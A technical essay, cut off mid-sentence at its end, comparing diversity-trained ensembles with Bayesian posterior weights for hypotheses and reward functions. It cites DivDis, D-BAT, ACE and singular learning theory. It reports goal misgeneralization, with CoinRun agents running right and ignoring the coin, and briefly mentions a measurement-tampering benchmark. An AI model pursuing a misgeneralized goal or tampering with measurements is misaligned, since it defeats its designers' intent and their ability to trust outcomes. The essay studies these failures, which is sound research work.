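# Losing hypothesis weights when ensembles are forced to disagree

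## What an ensemble and a posterior each say about competing reward functions

In machine learning, an ensemble is a group of models that learn the same task from the same data, and a Bayesian posterior is an assignment of probabilities to competing explanations of those data. Engineers use both to represent what a system has not yet learned. The difference between them matters most when the system's goal is uncertain, because several goals may fit the limited training data and yet can require opposite actions in a situation that training never covered. An ensemble whose members are trained to disagree can represent several of these goals, while a posterior also assigns a probability to each.

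### How one data set fits several goals

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual illustration, a network that learns to tell cows from camels in photographs. Most of the cows are photographed in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts, so the network can score well by classifying images from the background color alone. It then fails on a cow on a sandy beach.

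That is a thought experiment, but Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) had already shown the same failure in real photographs in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*. A commercial image-tagging service labelled a cow in an alpine pasture "cow" with confidence 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included water, beach and seashore, but no animal. They also had stronger evidence than a few pictures, from a classifier they trained on wildlife photographs taken by fixed, motion-triggered cameras. It misclassified 19% of the animal images from camera locations it had trained on and 41% of those from new locations.

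Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, sharpen the example until the ambiguity is total. Every training cow stands on grass and every training camel on sand. One classifier goes by the animal, another goes by the background, and both are perfect on the training data. More photographs of the same kind will never separate them, while a single labelled photograph of a cow in the desert does so at once. Each of the two is a hypothesis: one candidate predictor that fits the data. Lee and colleagues collect all such candidates in a near-optimal set,

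$$\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon} = \{f \in \mathcal{F} : \mathcal{L}_p(f) \le \varepsilon\},$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ contains every predictor under consideration, $\mathcal{L}_p(f)$ is the average loss of $f$ on the training distribution and $\varepsilon$ is a small threshold. A predictor is either in the set or out of it. The definition has no place for degrees.

The same thing happens with goals. A reward function gives a number to each step an agent takes (the state, the action and the next state), and the agent learns to collect as much reward as it can. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple platform game, where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go to the right" earn the same reward in those levels. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent generally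 ignored it and ran to the end. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the test, and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, hardly better than the 55.50% of a script that only moves right.

Training may fail to rule out a wrong goal even when some of the data contradict it. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call a training situation non-distinguishing if every best policy for the wrong goal is also a best policy for the true one (a policy is a rule for choosing actions). Suppose that a share $\alpha$ of training situations does distinguish the goals, and that training only gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable score, on a scale from 0 to 1. They prove that whenever $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, some policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere still counts as good enough.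 With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, one training situation in a hundred can distinguish the goals without ruling out the wrong one. They do not address how likely training is to find such a policy.

### Bayes' rule for a list of hypotheses

Probability enters with three terms. The prior $P(h_k)$ is the probability of hypothesis $h_k$ before anyone looks at the data. The likelihood $P(D \mid h_k)$ is how probable the observed data $D$ are if $h_k$ is true. The posterior $P(h_k \mid D)$ is the probability of $h_k$ afterwards, and it is what "hypothesis weight" means from here on. For a finite list of $K$ hypotheses, Bayes' rule connects them:

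$$P(h_k \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid h_k)\,P(h_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} P(D \mid h_j)\,P(h_j)}.$$

The denominator only makes the weights sum to one. It cancels in the ratio of two hypotheses' weights, so their posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio times the prior odds.

For a classifier, the likelihood is the probability it gives to the correct labels. A reward function does not predict anything by itself, so its likelihood also requires a model of how a person who wanted that reward would behave. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from demonstrations, provides such a model. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a common one, in which the demonstrator picks action $a$ in state $s$ with probability proportional to $e^{cQ(s,a)}$. Here $Q(s,a)$ is the expected total reward after that action if all later actions are optimal, and $c$ expresses confidence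 in the demonstrator's skill. *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2013) contains the version for a finite list of candidate rewards, with one update for each.

An example with made-up values illustrates the rule. A demonstrator in CoinRun has the coin to the left and the end of the level to the right, and steps left. Under each hypothesis, the better step is worth 1 and the other 0, so the step left is $e^c$ times as probable under "get the coin" as under "go to the right". With equal priors, the weight on the coin hypothesis becomes 0.73 if $c = 1$ and 0.95 if $c = 3$. The observation is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the assumption about the demonstrator. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states more generally that each model of the expert yields its own likelihood function.

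If the coin had been at the right-hand end, the observed step would have been equally probable under both hypotheses. There would still be a posterior, but the likelihood ratio would be 1, so the posterior odds would equal the prior odds.

A posterior can also be wrong. The standard check is calibration, which *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) describes as the match between forecasts and long-run frequencies. About 95% of the claims to which a calibrated system gives probability 0.95 turn out to be true. The paper adds that calibration is separate from accuracy. A forecaster who answers "50%" to every question in a set where half the answers are yes is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't show which questions are more likely to have a yes answer.

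### What makes up a weight in a neural network

A neural network's prior covers settings of its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, rather than a short list of hypotheses. A broad hypothesis such as "classify by background" corresponds to every setting that makes the network behave that way, and its weight is the total posterior probability of those settings. This weight depends on how well the hypothesis fits the data, on its prior probability, and on how many parameter settings express it.

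D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021) point out in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian* that networks with very different parameters can compute the same function. A hypothesis that the network can express with many parameter settings therefore starts with more weight than one that requires precise values.

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, give a formula with all three contributions in it. It comes from singular learning theory, the branch of statistics for models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. After $n$ training examples, the posterior probability of a region $\alpha$ of parameter space is approximately proportional to

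$$\exp\!\big(-[\,nL_\alpha + \lambda_\alpha \log n + c_\alpha\,]\big).$$

$L_\alpha$ is the average loss of the best setting in the region, so the first term measures fit. The constant $c_\alpha$ contains the region's prior probability and smaller corrections. The local learning coefficient, $\lambda_\alpha$, reflects the supply of parameter settings and is low when the network can shift many parameters without spoiling its predictions. In simple cases it equals half the number of independent directions in parameter space that change the loss. One solution in the toy network pins down three more parameters than another, so its coefficient is higher by 3/2 (8.5 against 7).

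If two hypotheses fit equally well and have equal constants, but their coefficients differ by 3/2, then at $n = 10{,}000$ the formula gives a ratio of $n^{3/2}$, or a million to one, in favour of the hypothesis with more room. Among solutions with equal fit, this advantage keeps growing with the amount of data, as *Programs as Singularities* (2025) also notes.

In the cow and camel example, the data can favour the animal hypothesis or the background hypothesis even though both contain a perfect classifier. The likelihood of a broad hypothesis is an average over all of its parameter settings, so two hypotheses with equally good best settings can have very different likelihoods. Two hypotheses in the near-optimal set therefore need not have equal weight.

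Fit and room can also pull in opposite directions. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, carry the formula over to reinforcement learning, with policies in place of predictors and regret (the shortfall from the best achievable score) in place of loss. A simple policy with higher regret can outweigh a better but more complex one while data are few. The balance tips at a sample size $n^*$ that satisfies

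$$\frac{n^*}{\log n^*} = \frac{\delta\lambda}{\delta G},$$

where $\delta\lambda$ is the difference in learning coefficients and $\delta G$ the difference in regret. If the coefficients differ by 10 and the regrets by 0.01 (again made-up values), the simple policy stays ahead until about 9,100 episodes. The prior enters only through constant terms, though these can matter when $n$ is small, and a different prior can delay the switch or remove it.

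Elliott and colleagues looked for this pattern in a grid world where a mouse searches for cheese that often lies in the top-left corner. Early in training, the agent moved up and left wherever the cheese was, but later it went straight to the cheese. The estimated coefficient rose sharply at the transitions between such stages. This fits the theory, but the theory describes an idealised Bayesian learner. How that learner's posterior relates to the networks that ordinary gradient training produces is still an open problem.

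A short list of weights can still summarize all this fairly. When the posterior sits almost entirely in two regions, it is a mixture of two parts with one weight each, as *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes. But the weights are sensitive to small differences between the regions. A gap of 2.9 between their bracketed sums means odds of 19 to 1, and the constant terms alone can produce a gap of that size.

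### Reading an ensemble as a belief

The members of an ensemble don't come with weights, so the user has to choose them. Almost everyone weights all $K$ members equally, at $1/K$ each. For example, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues train several networks (five by default) from different random starting points and treat them as a "uniformly-weighted mixture model", averaging their predictions.

Counting the ensemble members that reach a hypothesis is a well-justified way to estimate its weight if the members are random draws from the posterior. A hypothesis with probability 0.95 then turns up in about 19 of 20 draws. Independently trained networks only roughly approximate such draws because, as D'Angelo and Fortuin stress, they aren't guaranteed to sample the right distribution. Still, the number of members that reach a hypothesis carries some information about its weight.

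A diversity objective removes that information. It is an extra training term that rewards members for making different predictions, usually on target data, meaning unlabelled inputs from the situation in which the system will be used. In Lee and colleagues' version, the members are heads, which share most of one network and differ in their final part. If there are two heads and two hypotheses, and the objective works as intended, one head ends up on each hypothesis. Counting heads then gives each hypothesis a weight of one half, whether the posterior was 0.5 and 0.5 or 0.999 and 0.001.

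Armstrong and colleagues used an ensemble's output this way. Their algorithm produced two candidate reward functions for CoinRun, one for the coin and one for the right-hand end, and a "prudent" agent maximised their average. It got the coin in 65.42% of levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent. Equal weights did no harm in CoinRun, where an agent can try for both goals, but they came from the decision to take an average and not from any evidence about the two goals.

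An ensemble loses the hypothesis weights when the pressure to disagree is not derived from the posterior. D'Angelo and Fortuin do derive their repulsion term from the posterior, and their ensemble converges to the true posterior, including its weights, as the number of members goes to infinity.

### A robot and a desk

The comparisons that follow use one example, in which a household robot can clear a desk or leave it alone. Under hypothesis 1 the owner wants the desk cleared, and under hypothesis 2 the papers on it matter. The numbers are invented, and the units are arbitrary.

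| | Hypothesis 1: owner wants it cleared | Hypothesis 2: the papers matter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of clearing the desk | +10 | −30 |
| Value of doing nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Posterior weight | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Weight from a two-member ensemble forced to disagree | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The robot could have reached its posterior of 0.95 by starting with even odds and then seeing behaviour 19 times as probable from an owner who wants a clear desk as from one who doesn't. It could also have started with odds of 19 to 1 and seen nothing informative. Either way, the weights are calibrated only if, across many homes where the robot would state 0.95, about 95 owners in 100 do want the desk cleared. In the last row of the table, by contrast, training produced two hypotheses, and the weights of one half come from the custom of treating two listed hypotheses as equally likely.

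Lee and colleagues argue that the training data alone give "insufficient reason to prefer" any member of the near-optimal set, so a learner should spread its belief over the set as widely as it can. A Bayesian can reply that the prior and the number of parameter settings that produce each reward function are also reasons to prefer some members, and that a robot that ignores them treats a 5% risk to the papers as a 50% risk. Lee and colleagues and the Bayesian disagree about whether a learner needs only a list of possibilities or also their probabilities.

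## The case for a covering set of hypotheses without weights

The case that Lee and colleagues make for an unweighted list starts from the near-optimal set, whose members give such similar answers on the training distribution that more data of the same kind can't rank them. (Strictly, this holds only when $\varepsilon$ is zero, because over many examples a small difference in average loss can amount to long odds.)

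Lee and colleagues cite the principle of maximum entropy to argue that belief should spread over the whole set. Under this principle, a reasoner holds the most spread-out belief that the available information allows. With two hypotheses and no other information, each gets a weight of one half, so the principle assigns equal weights rather than removing them. The result also depends on what one counts as a possibility. There are $2^{100}$ ways to label a hundred target photographs as cows or camels, and believing equally in each of them gives every photograph an even chance of being either animal, whatever the classifier learned in training. Lee and colleagues admit that such principles are "notably difficult to implement" and never compute a maximum-entropy distribution. The principle is better read as their reason for wanting a broad set of hypotheses than as a derivation of uniform weights.

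This approach compares predictors on the target data alone. Two predictors count as the same if they agree on every target input, so comparing them only requires comparing finite lists of answers. The learner then needs a few predictors that differ where people will use the system, plus some later information to choose among them. On this view, weights are unnecessary because a person picks one predictor from the set before anyone acts on it.

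### How DivDis trains heads to differ

Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis (short for "Diversify and Disambiguate"), trains $N$ heads on a shared network. It uses labelled source data, which are the ordinary training data, and unlabelled target data. Training minimises a sum of three terms:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} F_i \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} I_{ij} \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i.$$

The first term adds up each head's cross-entropy $F_i$, the usual penalty for giving the correct label a low probability. This term keeps every head accurate on the source data. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much the other two terms count.

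The second term compares each pair of heads on the target data. It is their mutual information,

$$I_{ij} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\hat{y}_i, \hat{y}_j)\,\|\,p(\hat{y}_i)\,p(\hat{y}_j)\big),$$

where $\hat{y}_i$ is the answer of head $i$ and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. The mutual information is zero when the heads are statistically independent, so that one head's answer gives no clue to the other's.

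A head could satisfy both of these terms by fitting the source data and labeling every target photograph "cow", since a constant prediction is independent of any other head's predictions. The third term prevents this with a penalty $R_i$, which grows as the share of target data that head $i$ assigns to each label moves away from an expected share, such as that label's share in the source data.

A simpler design would reward the heads for giving opposite answers. Lee and colleagues reject it because one head can reverse another's answers without using any new feature. If one head answers "cow" for grass in the target photographs and the other answers "camel", they disagree everywhere even though both use only the background. Minimising mutual information does not reward such a pair, because each head's answer determines the other's. Two independent heads, by contrast, agree on half of the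 target inputs if the two labels are equally common.

The objective has no term for a hypothesis's prior probability or for the number of parameter settings that implement it, so the posterior weights don't affect the objective.

### Choosing a head with a few labels

After training, a person labels a few target inputs, and DivDis keeps the head with the highest accuracy on them. Lee and colleagues mostly use two heads and 16 labels, which they request for the inputs on which the heads disagree most. They also describe a way to choose a head without target labels, using Grad-CAM to highlight the parts of an image on which a prediction depends. A person who sees that one head responds to the background can then reject it.

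They also bound the number of labels required. Suppose that the person labels a random sample of the target data and that the best head's error rate is lower than the second-best head's by $\Delta$. Then

$$m = \frac{2(\log 2N - \log \delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

labels suffice to find the best of $N$ heads with probability at least $1-\delta$. For a gap of 0.5 and $\delta = 0.05$, that is 36 labels for two heads and 54 for twenty. The formula contains no prior, so the guarantee is just as good for a hypothesis that looked very unlikely after training. But it only promises the best head on the list, and the best head may still be a bad one.

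Bayes' rule shows why the lost weights might matter little once labels arrive. Suppose, with made-up values, that the posterior odds are 999 to 1 against the animal hypothesis, and that each hypothesis gives probability 0.99 to its own answer on a photograph where the two differ. Each label that favours the animal hypothesis multiplies its odds by 99, so after two such labels the odds are about 10 to 1 in its favour. A hypothesis that was left off the list can't recover this way, so someone who expects labels has reason to care more about coverage than about weights.

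### What the heads found

Lee and colleagues first tried DivDis on points in a plane. The labelled points lay only in the top-left and bottom-right quarters, so a vertical and a horizontal boundary separated the two classes equally well. The unlabelled points covered all four quarters. The two heads had similar boundaries for about the first hundred training steps, but then the boundaries moved apart until each head used a different coordinate. With 20 heads, each restricted to a straight boundary, the lines spread across the whole range that the labelled points allowed.

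A harder test used Waterbirds, a set of photographs in which researchers pasted birds onto land or water backgrounds. In the version that Lee and colleagues call Waterbirds-CC, every labelled waterbird is on water and every labelled landbird is on land. They report accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Ordinary training got 7.0%, and DivDis got 82.4%. Group DRO, which trains for the worst-performing group, got 47.1%, but it needs some labelled exceptions to the pattern and here had none.

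The most telling comparison was with two independently trained networks. Their worst-group accuracy was 34.8%, and using the same kind of labels to pick the better network raised it only to 36.0%, so neither network had become a good bird classifier. If one had estimated weights by counting members, as one might with an ordinary ensemble, the bird hypothesis would have received hardly any weight. This is the best evidence available for leaving the list unweighted, because the default weights would have steered the user away from the intended answer. But the benchmark's designers chose the bird as the right answer, so the result can't show how often people want the hypothesis that networks neglect.

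DivDis also needed few labels. On Waterbirds-CC and on a set of celebrity faces, it beat two methods that trained on 128 labelled target examples while using only 4 itself. One of these methods added the 128 examples to the training set, and the other retrained the network's last layer on them. DivDis also had the unlabelled target images, which partly explains the gap.

Coverage was less complete when there were more hypotheses to find. In one task, each input was a collage of four small pictures from four image collections, and any one of the four predicted the label perfectly in training. DivDis had four heads, enough for one per hypothesis. It reached 99.4% accuracy on the easiest picture (a handwritten digit) but 53.4% on the hardest (a vehicle), barely above the 50% expected from guessing. A network trained directly on the vehicle picture gets 68.7%.

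The gains were also smaller on a naturally occurring correlation. In chest X-rays, a classifier can learn to detect the drain that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung instead of the collapsed lung itself. Lee and colleagues measured how well a classifier ranks diseased patients above healthy ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For patients without a drain, DivDis scored 0.737 and ordinary training scored 0.717.

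### A worst-case argument for disagreement

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, defend a covering set without appealing to maximum entropy. They assume that at least one predictor with the lowest possible training loss is also right on the target data. Write $\mathcal{H}^*$ for the set of predictors with the lowest training loss, $h_1$ for a trained network and $h_{\text{true}}$ for the correct labelling. Then

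$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}(h_1, h_{\text{true}}) \le \max_{h_2 \in \mathcal{H}^*} \mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}(h_1, h_2),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}$ measures how much two labellings differ on the target data. In words, the network's error can't exceed its disagreement with the most different predictor that fits the training data equally well. To guard against the worst case, a learner should therefore find that predictor and add it to the ensemble. If the members are spread out widely enough, at least one of them lies fairly close to the truth, wherever the truth is.

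This argument uses no probabilities, so it supports doing without weights more directly than the maximum-entropy argument does. Someone who wants a guarantee that holds whichever hypothesis is true doesn't need to know that one of them is unlikely. The usual drawback of worst-case reasoning applies, which is that a far-fetched predictor counts as much as a plausible one.

The resulting method, D-BAT (from "Diversity-By-disAgreement Training"), trains the first network normally. It trains the second to fit the same labels, with an added penalty on each target input equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the two networks answer differently. Pagliardini and colleagues train the networks one after the other because joint training proved unstable. They tested D-BAT on handwritten digits, where each digit had its own color in training but a random color in the test. Ordinary training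 scored 12.3%, while the better of two D-BAT networks scored 90.2%. Accuracy at detecting tumors in tissue images from an unfamiliar hospital rose from 80.3% to 93.1%.

The D-BAT paper also averages the networks' predictions and treats the result as a measure of uncertainty. The ensembles were trained on five classes of picture, then tested on pictures from other classes. D-BAT's confidence was mostly below 0.7, while an ordinary ensemble's was often above 0.9. Low confidence is appropriate there, since none of the available answers was correct. But members trained to contradict each other will also produce a low-confidence average on ambiguous inputs, even if the posterior strongly favours one answer. The experiment therefore does not show that D-BAT's confidence is calibrated.

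### How much disagreement to ask for

D-BAT pushes its networks to disagree on every target input, and DivDis pushes its heads to be independent. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) tests what happens when the target data don't suit these demands. (OOD means "out-of-distribution", or unlike the training data.) The result depends on the mix rate, which is the share of target inputs on which the right and wrong hypotheses give different answers.

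They worked with a task much like Lee and colleagues' plane, where the first hypothesis is wrong and the second has to find the right boundary. They proved that D-BAT finds it if the mix rate is 1. At that rate, a version of DivDis that trains its heads in sequence stops halfway, at a diagonal. If the mix rate is 0.5, the DivDis version finds the right boundary and D-BAT rotates past it. The pattern held for images that join a handwritten digit to a car or truck. Each method did best near a different mix rate, and its accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points away from that rate. Neither adding hypotheses nor changing the strength of the disagreement term recovered the lost accuracy.

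This affects the choice between a list and a posterior. The list is supposed to contain the hypotheses that the training data left open, but here its entries change with the proportions of an unlabelled data set. A user who doesn't know the mix rate can't tell whether a head represents a real alternative or a compromise that happened to score well on the objective.

The most developed reply comes from concept extrapolation, a research programme that Stuart Armstrong pursues at the company Aligned AI. Concept extrapolation means extending a concept learned in training to situations where its old definition no longer settles every case. Armstrong and colleagues built their CoinRun agents as part of this programme. One was the prudent agent, which averaged two candidate rewards. Another could show a person an image for each candidate and learn which was correct. After a single bit of human feedback,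 this agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 65.42% for the prudent agent.

Armstrong and colleagues described the underlying algorithm, ACE ("Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation"), only as proprietary. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for images and text in full. It aims for hypotheses that disagree only where there is reason to. If 100 of 1,000 target photographs show an animal on the "wrong" background, a perfect animal classifier and a perfect background classifier differ on those 100. D-BAT trains for disagreement on all 1,000, and DivDis trains for disagreement on about 500 if the labels are balanced, so both penalise the correct pair.

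With ACE, the user instead sets a lower bound on the mix rate. With two heads and a bound of 0.1, ACE selects the 50 photographs on which the first head is currently most likely to answer "cow" and the second "camel", and trains the heads to give those answers more confidently. It does the same for the 50 most likely to get the reverse answers. It does not apply this training to the rest of the target data. The bound starts at zero and rises during training, so small initial differences between the heads can grow into distinct hypotheses.

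Daniels and colleagues describe ACE's advantage in terms of proper scoring. A loss is proper in their sense if no other answer scores better than the correct one. ACE meets this condition as long as the user's bounds don't exceed the true rates of each kind of disagreement. DivDis meets it only when the right hypotheses are independent on the target data, and D-BAT only when they are exact opposites. The result concerns which hypotheses are on the list, not their weights, so it doesn't reward honest probabilities as proper scoring rules do in forecasting. Because ties are possible, other pairs of heads may also score as well as the correct pair.

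In tests on six data sets with mix rates from 0.1 to 1, ACE with a bound of 0.1 did best when the true rate was 0.1, but its accuracy fell as the rate rose. With a bound of 0.5, it beat the other methods at rates of 0.5 and above and did poorly below that. The user therefore still has to know something about the target data, though a safe lower bound on the mix rate is easier to get than its exact value. The user can also compare ACE's training settings by their loss on held-out source data and unlabelled target data. Daniels and colleagues report competitive results on a language-model benchmark for measurement tampering, where a classifier must tell good outcomes from cases in which only the measurements look good.

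### The network's own preferences

The other half of the criticism is harder to fix with a better objective. A large neural network can fit the training data and produce any labels on the target data. Most of these labellings don't match any concept a person would recognise. Benoit and colleagues prove that disagreement alone can't find the useful ones. For $n$ target inputs and two classes, there is a set of $2n-1$ hypotheses in which any two agree on at most half the inputs and none is right more than half the time. With 1,024 photographs, the set contains 2,047 hypotheses.

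DivDis and D-BAT nevertheless succeed with two members, which Benoit and colleagues attribute to the network's inductive biases, the tendencies that determine which predictor it learns when the data allow several. These come from its architecture and from any earlier training on other images. They ran both methods on Waterbirds-CC and on photographs of household objects, each with a range of networks, and let an oracle pick the best hypothesis every time. The second-best network trailed the best by 10 to 20 percentage points. No network was best on both data sets, and accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image benchmark, did not reliably predict which would do well. Because the oracle always picked the best hypothesis available, these losses must come from the lack of a good hypothesis in the set, rather than from a bad choice at the labelling stage.

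Adding hypotheses didn't improve worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-CC. Going from two hypotheses to five left D-BAT with its second-best network at 57.1%, while DivDis went from 49.4% to 48.4%. DivDis got worse with 64 heads. Lee and colleagues did get better results with four heads than with two on the collage task, but that task had four features built into it. Extra heads seem to help only when there are more easily learned features than heads.

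Which network works better also depends on the target data. Benoit and colleagues built two sets of unlabelled images and trained D-BAT on each, using the same labelled data, with a simple fully connected network and with ResNet18, a standard image network. The simple network scored 89.2% to ResNet18's 56.7% on one set, but 55.4% to ResNet18's 77.0% on the other. They constructed the sets to produce this reversal and tried only D-BAT, so the result shows that the effect can be large, but not that it usually is.

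Defenders can reply that every learner, including a Bayesian, depends on inductive bias. A prior that treats all labellings of the target data as equally probable yields a posterior that is uninformative about new inputs. Benoit and colleagues refute the idea that disagreement alone produces a covering set, but not all designers of these methods claim that it does. Pagliardini and colleagues describe D-BAT as a search among the "top-k simplest hypotheses", so simplicity already helps determine which hypotheses are included.

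A Bayesian can object to this reply by asking why, if the network's inductive bias is good enough to rule out an astronomical number of absurd labellings, the learner should ignore it when only two candidates remain. The defenders' best answer is that the bias separates "classify by animal" and "classify by background" from gibberish, but between those two it may lean towards the background, as the independently trained networks did on Waterbirds-CC. Someone who holds this view can use the bias to list the candidates and only new labels to rank them. Whether that is wise depends on how often the simpler hypothesis is wrong outside benchmarks built to make it wrong, and none of these experiments measures that.

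The case also depends on whether the new labels arrive. Most of the large gains for DivDis and D-BAT were achieved by a single selected member. On the hospital images, however, D-BAT's averaged predictions were right 91.9% of the time, compared with 80.9% for an ordinary ensemble, so a list of hypotheses can be useful before anyone selects one. But accuracy counts all mistakes equally, so this result doesn't show how a system should act on an unresolved list when some mistakes are much worse than others.

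There is even less evidence about goals than about photographs. In reinforcement learning, Abdel Sadek and colleagues (2025) took a different approach. They assumed that once training reaches a situation that distinguishes the goals, a reliable reward signal favours the true one. They left for future work the case where the true goal stays underspecified even in that situation, which is the case a list of candidate rewards is meant to handle.

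## The case for keeping posterior weights

The Bayesian objection to an unweighted list starts with the threshold $\varepsilon$ that determines which heads are included. The threshold applies to a head's average loss, but the likelihood depends on its total loss over all the training examples. With many examples, a tiny difference in average loss becomes a large difference in total loss.

### From a loss difference to odds

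A head's cross-entropy loss on one example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label, in units called nats. If the examples are independent, the probability of all $n$ labels is the product of the separate probabilities, so its logarithm is $-n$ times the average loss. For two heads with average losses $L_1$ and $L_2$,

$$\frac{P(D \mid h_1)}{P(D \mid h_2)} = e^{\,n(L_2 - L_1)}.$$

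Suppose the threshold is 0.02 and the two heads have losses of 0.010 and 0.011. Both pass, and both may classify every training photograph correctly. The geometric mean of the probabilities they give the correct label is 99.0% for the first head and 98.9% for the second. Yet with 10,000 examples, the data favour the first head by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000 to 1.

| Difference in average loss | Odds, 1,000 examples | Odds, 10,000 examples | Odds, 100,000 examples |
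| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0001 nats | 1.1 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 22,000 to 1 |
| 0.0003 nats | 1.3 to 1 | 20 to 1 | 10 trillion to 1 |
| 0.001 nats | 2.7 to 1 | 22,000 to 1 | about $10^{43}$ to 1 |

A difference of 0.0003 over 10,000 examples gives a likelihood ratio of $e^3$, or about 20. This is about enough to produce the 19 to 1 odds in the desk example, and it is the same ratio as for the single step to the left in the CoinRun example with $c = 3$.

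A fixed threshold can therefore treat two heads as equal when the odds between them are as high as $e^{n\varepsilon}$. To keep those odds to at most 19 to 1, the threshold would have to be below $2.9/n$, which is 0.0003 for 10,000 examples. A threshold can also exclude a head that fits almost as well as one it keeps. With 10,000 examples and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a head with a loss of 0.0101 is excluded, although the odds in favour of a head at 0.0100 are only 2.7 to 1.

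Exceptions to a pattern show why this matters for goals and concepts. Suppose that one of the 10,000 training photographs shows a camel on grass. The animal head gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 and the background head gives it 0.01. That photograph alone favours the animal hypothesis by 99 to 1, yet it raises the background head's average loss by less than 0.0005. No threshold that a practitioner would be likely to choose would register it. (A large network might instead memorise the photograph and go by the background everywhere else. Its loss would then be as low as the animal head's, and the cost of the exception would show up in the precise parameter settings that memorising requires.)

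### What the calculation assumes

The formula assumes that examples are independent. If a motion-triggered camera shoots bursts of ten nearly identical frames, 10,000 photographs provide about as much evidence as 1,000 independent ones, and a difference of 0.001 nats per photograph corresponds to odds of 2.7 to 1 instead of 22,000 to 1.

It also needs a well-specified likelihood, meaning that one of the hypotheses correctly describes how the labels arise. If one of two hypotheses fixed in advance is correct, the chance that the data favour the other by 22,000 to 1 or more is at most 1 in 22,000. This bound does not hold when both hypotheses are wrong. One head may then score 0.001 nats better because it is slightly more confident on easy photographs, regardless of whether it relies on the animal or the background. Both heads were also fitted to the same data, so the gap may partly reflect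 how well each was trained.

Finally, the figures in the table are posterior odds only if the two hypotheses have equal priors.

Defenders of an unweighted list are right about one important case, when the correlation in training is perfect. Lee and colleagues built their benchmarks around this case. Both heads can get their loss to almost zero, so the exponent is almost zero as well. Only the prior and the number of parameter settings behind each hypothesis can then separate them, and whether a neural network's prior deserves that much trust is a separate dispute. The argument from likelihood is strongest when the correlation is very good but not perfect, because a threshold then treats the hypotheses as tied even though the data have largely settled which is better.

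### Repulsion derived from the posterior

A learner can keep ensemble members apart without giving up the weights. D'Angelo and Fortuin do it by choosing the repulsion so that the members spread out in the same proportions as the posterior. If $\theta_i$ is the parameter setting of member $i$ and $\eta$ is a small step size, each training step changes it by

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + \eta\left[\nabla \log p(\theta_i \mid D) \;-\; \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \nabla_{\theta_i}\, \kappa(\theta_i,\theta_j)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \kappa(\theta_i,\theta_j)}\right].$$

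The first term moves the member towards settings with a higher posterior density. On its own it gives an ordinary ensemble, in which every member moves to a nearby peak of the posterior and stays there. The second term, the repulsion, uses a kernel $\kappa$ to measure how similar two members are. The kernel is typically $\exp(-\lVert\theta_i-\theta_j\rVert^2/\ell)$, which is 1 for identical members and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the constant $\ell$. Subtracting the kernel's gradient pushes each member away from its close neighbours and leaves distant members almost unaffected.

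The fraction looks arbitrary, but it follows from treating the members as a sample from some density $\rho$ over parameter settings. A standard way to estimate such a density is to put a smooth bump on each member and average the bumps:

$$\rho(\theta) \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \kappa(\theta, \theta_j),$$

up to a constant factor. The gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of the function divided by the function, so the gradient of $\log \rho$ at $\theta_i$ is exactly the fraction in the update. Each member therefore moves along $\nabla \log p(\theta \mid D) - \nabla \log \rho(\theta)$, which is uphill on the posterior and downhill on the ensemble's own density.

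Moving all the members this way reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $\rho$ to the posterior as steeply as possible, for a suitable notion of distance between distributions. The movement stops when the two gradients cancel everywhere, so that $\log \rho$ and $\log p(\theta \mid D)$ differ only by a constant. Both densities integrate to one, so the constant is zero and $\rho$ is the posterior. Until then, members move away from regions where they are more crowded than they would be under the posterior. With a handful of members, the average of the bumps is a crude estimate of $\rho$. The guarantee holds only in the limit of infinitely many members and ever narrower bumps, where the estimate becomes exact.

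D'Angelo and Fortuin took the idea from Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD), which Qiang Liu and Dilin Wang introduced in 2016. In SVGD, a member doesn't simply follow the posterior's gradient at its own position. It follows an average over all the members, with more influence for those that are close by:

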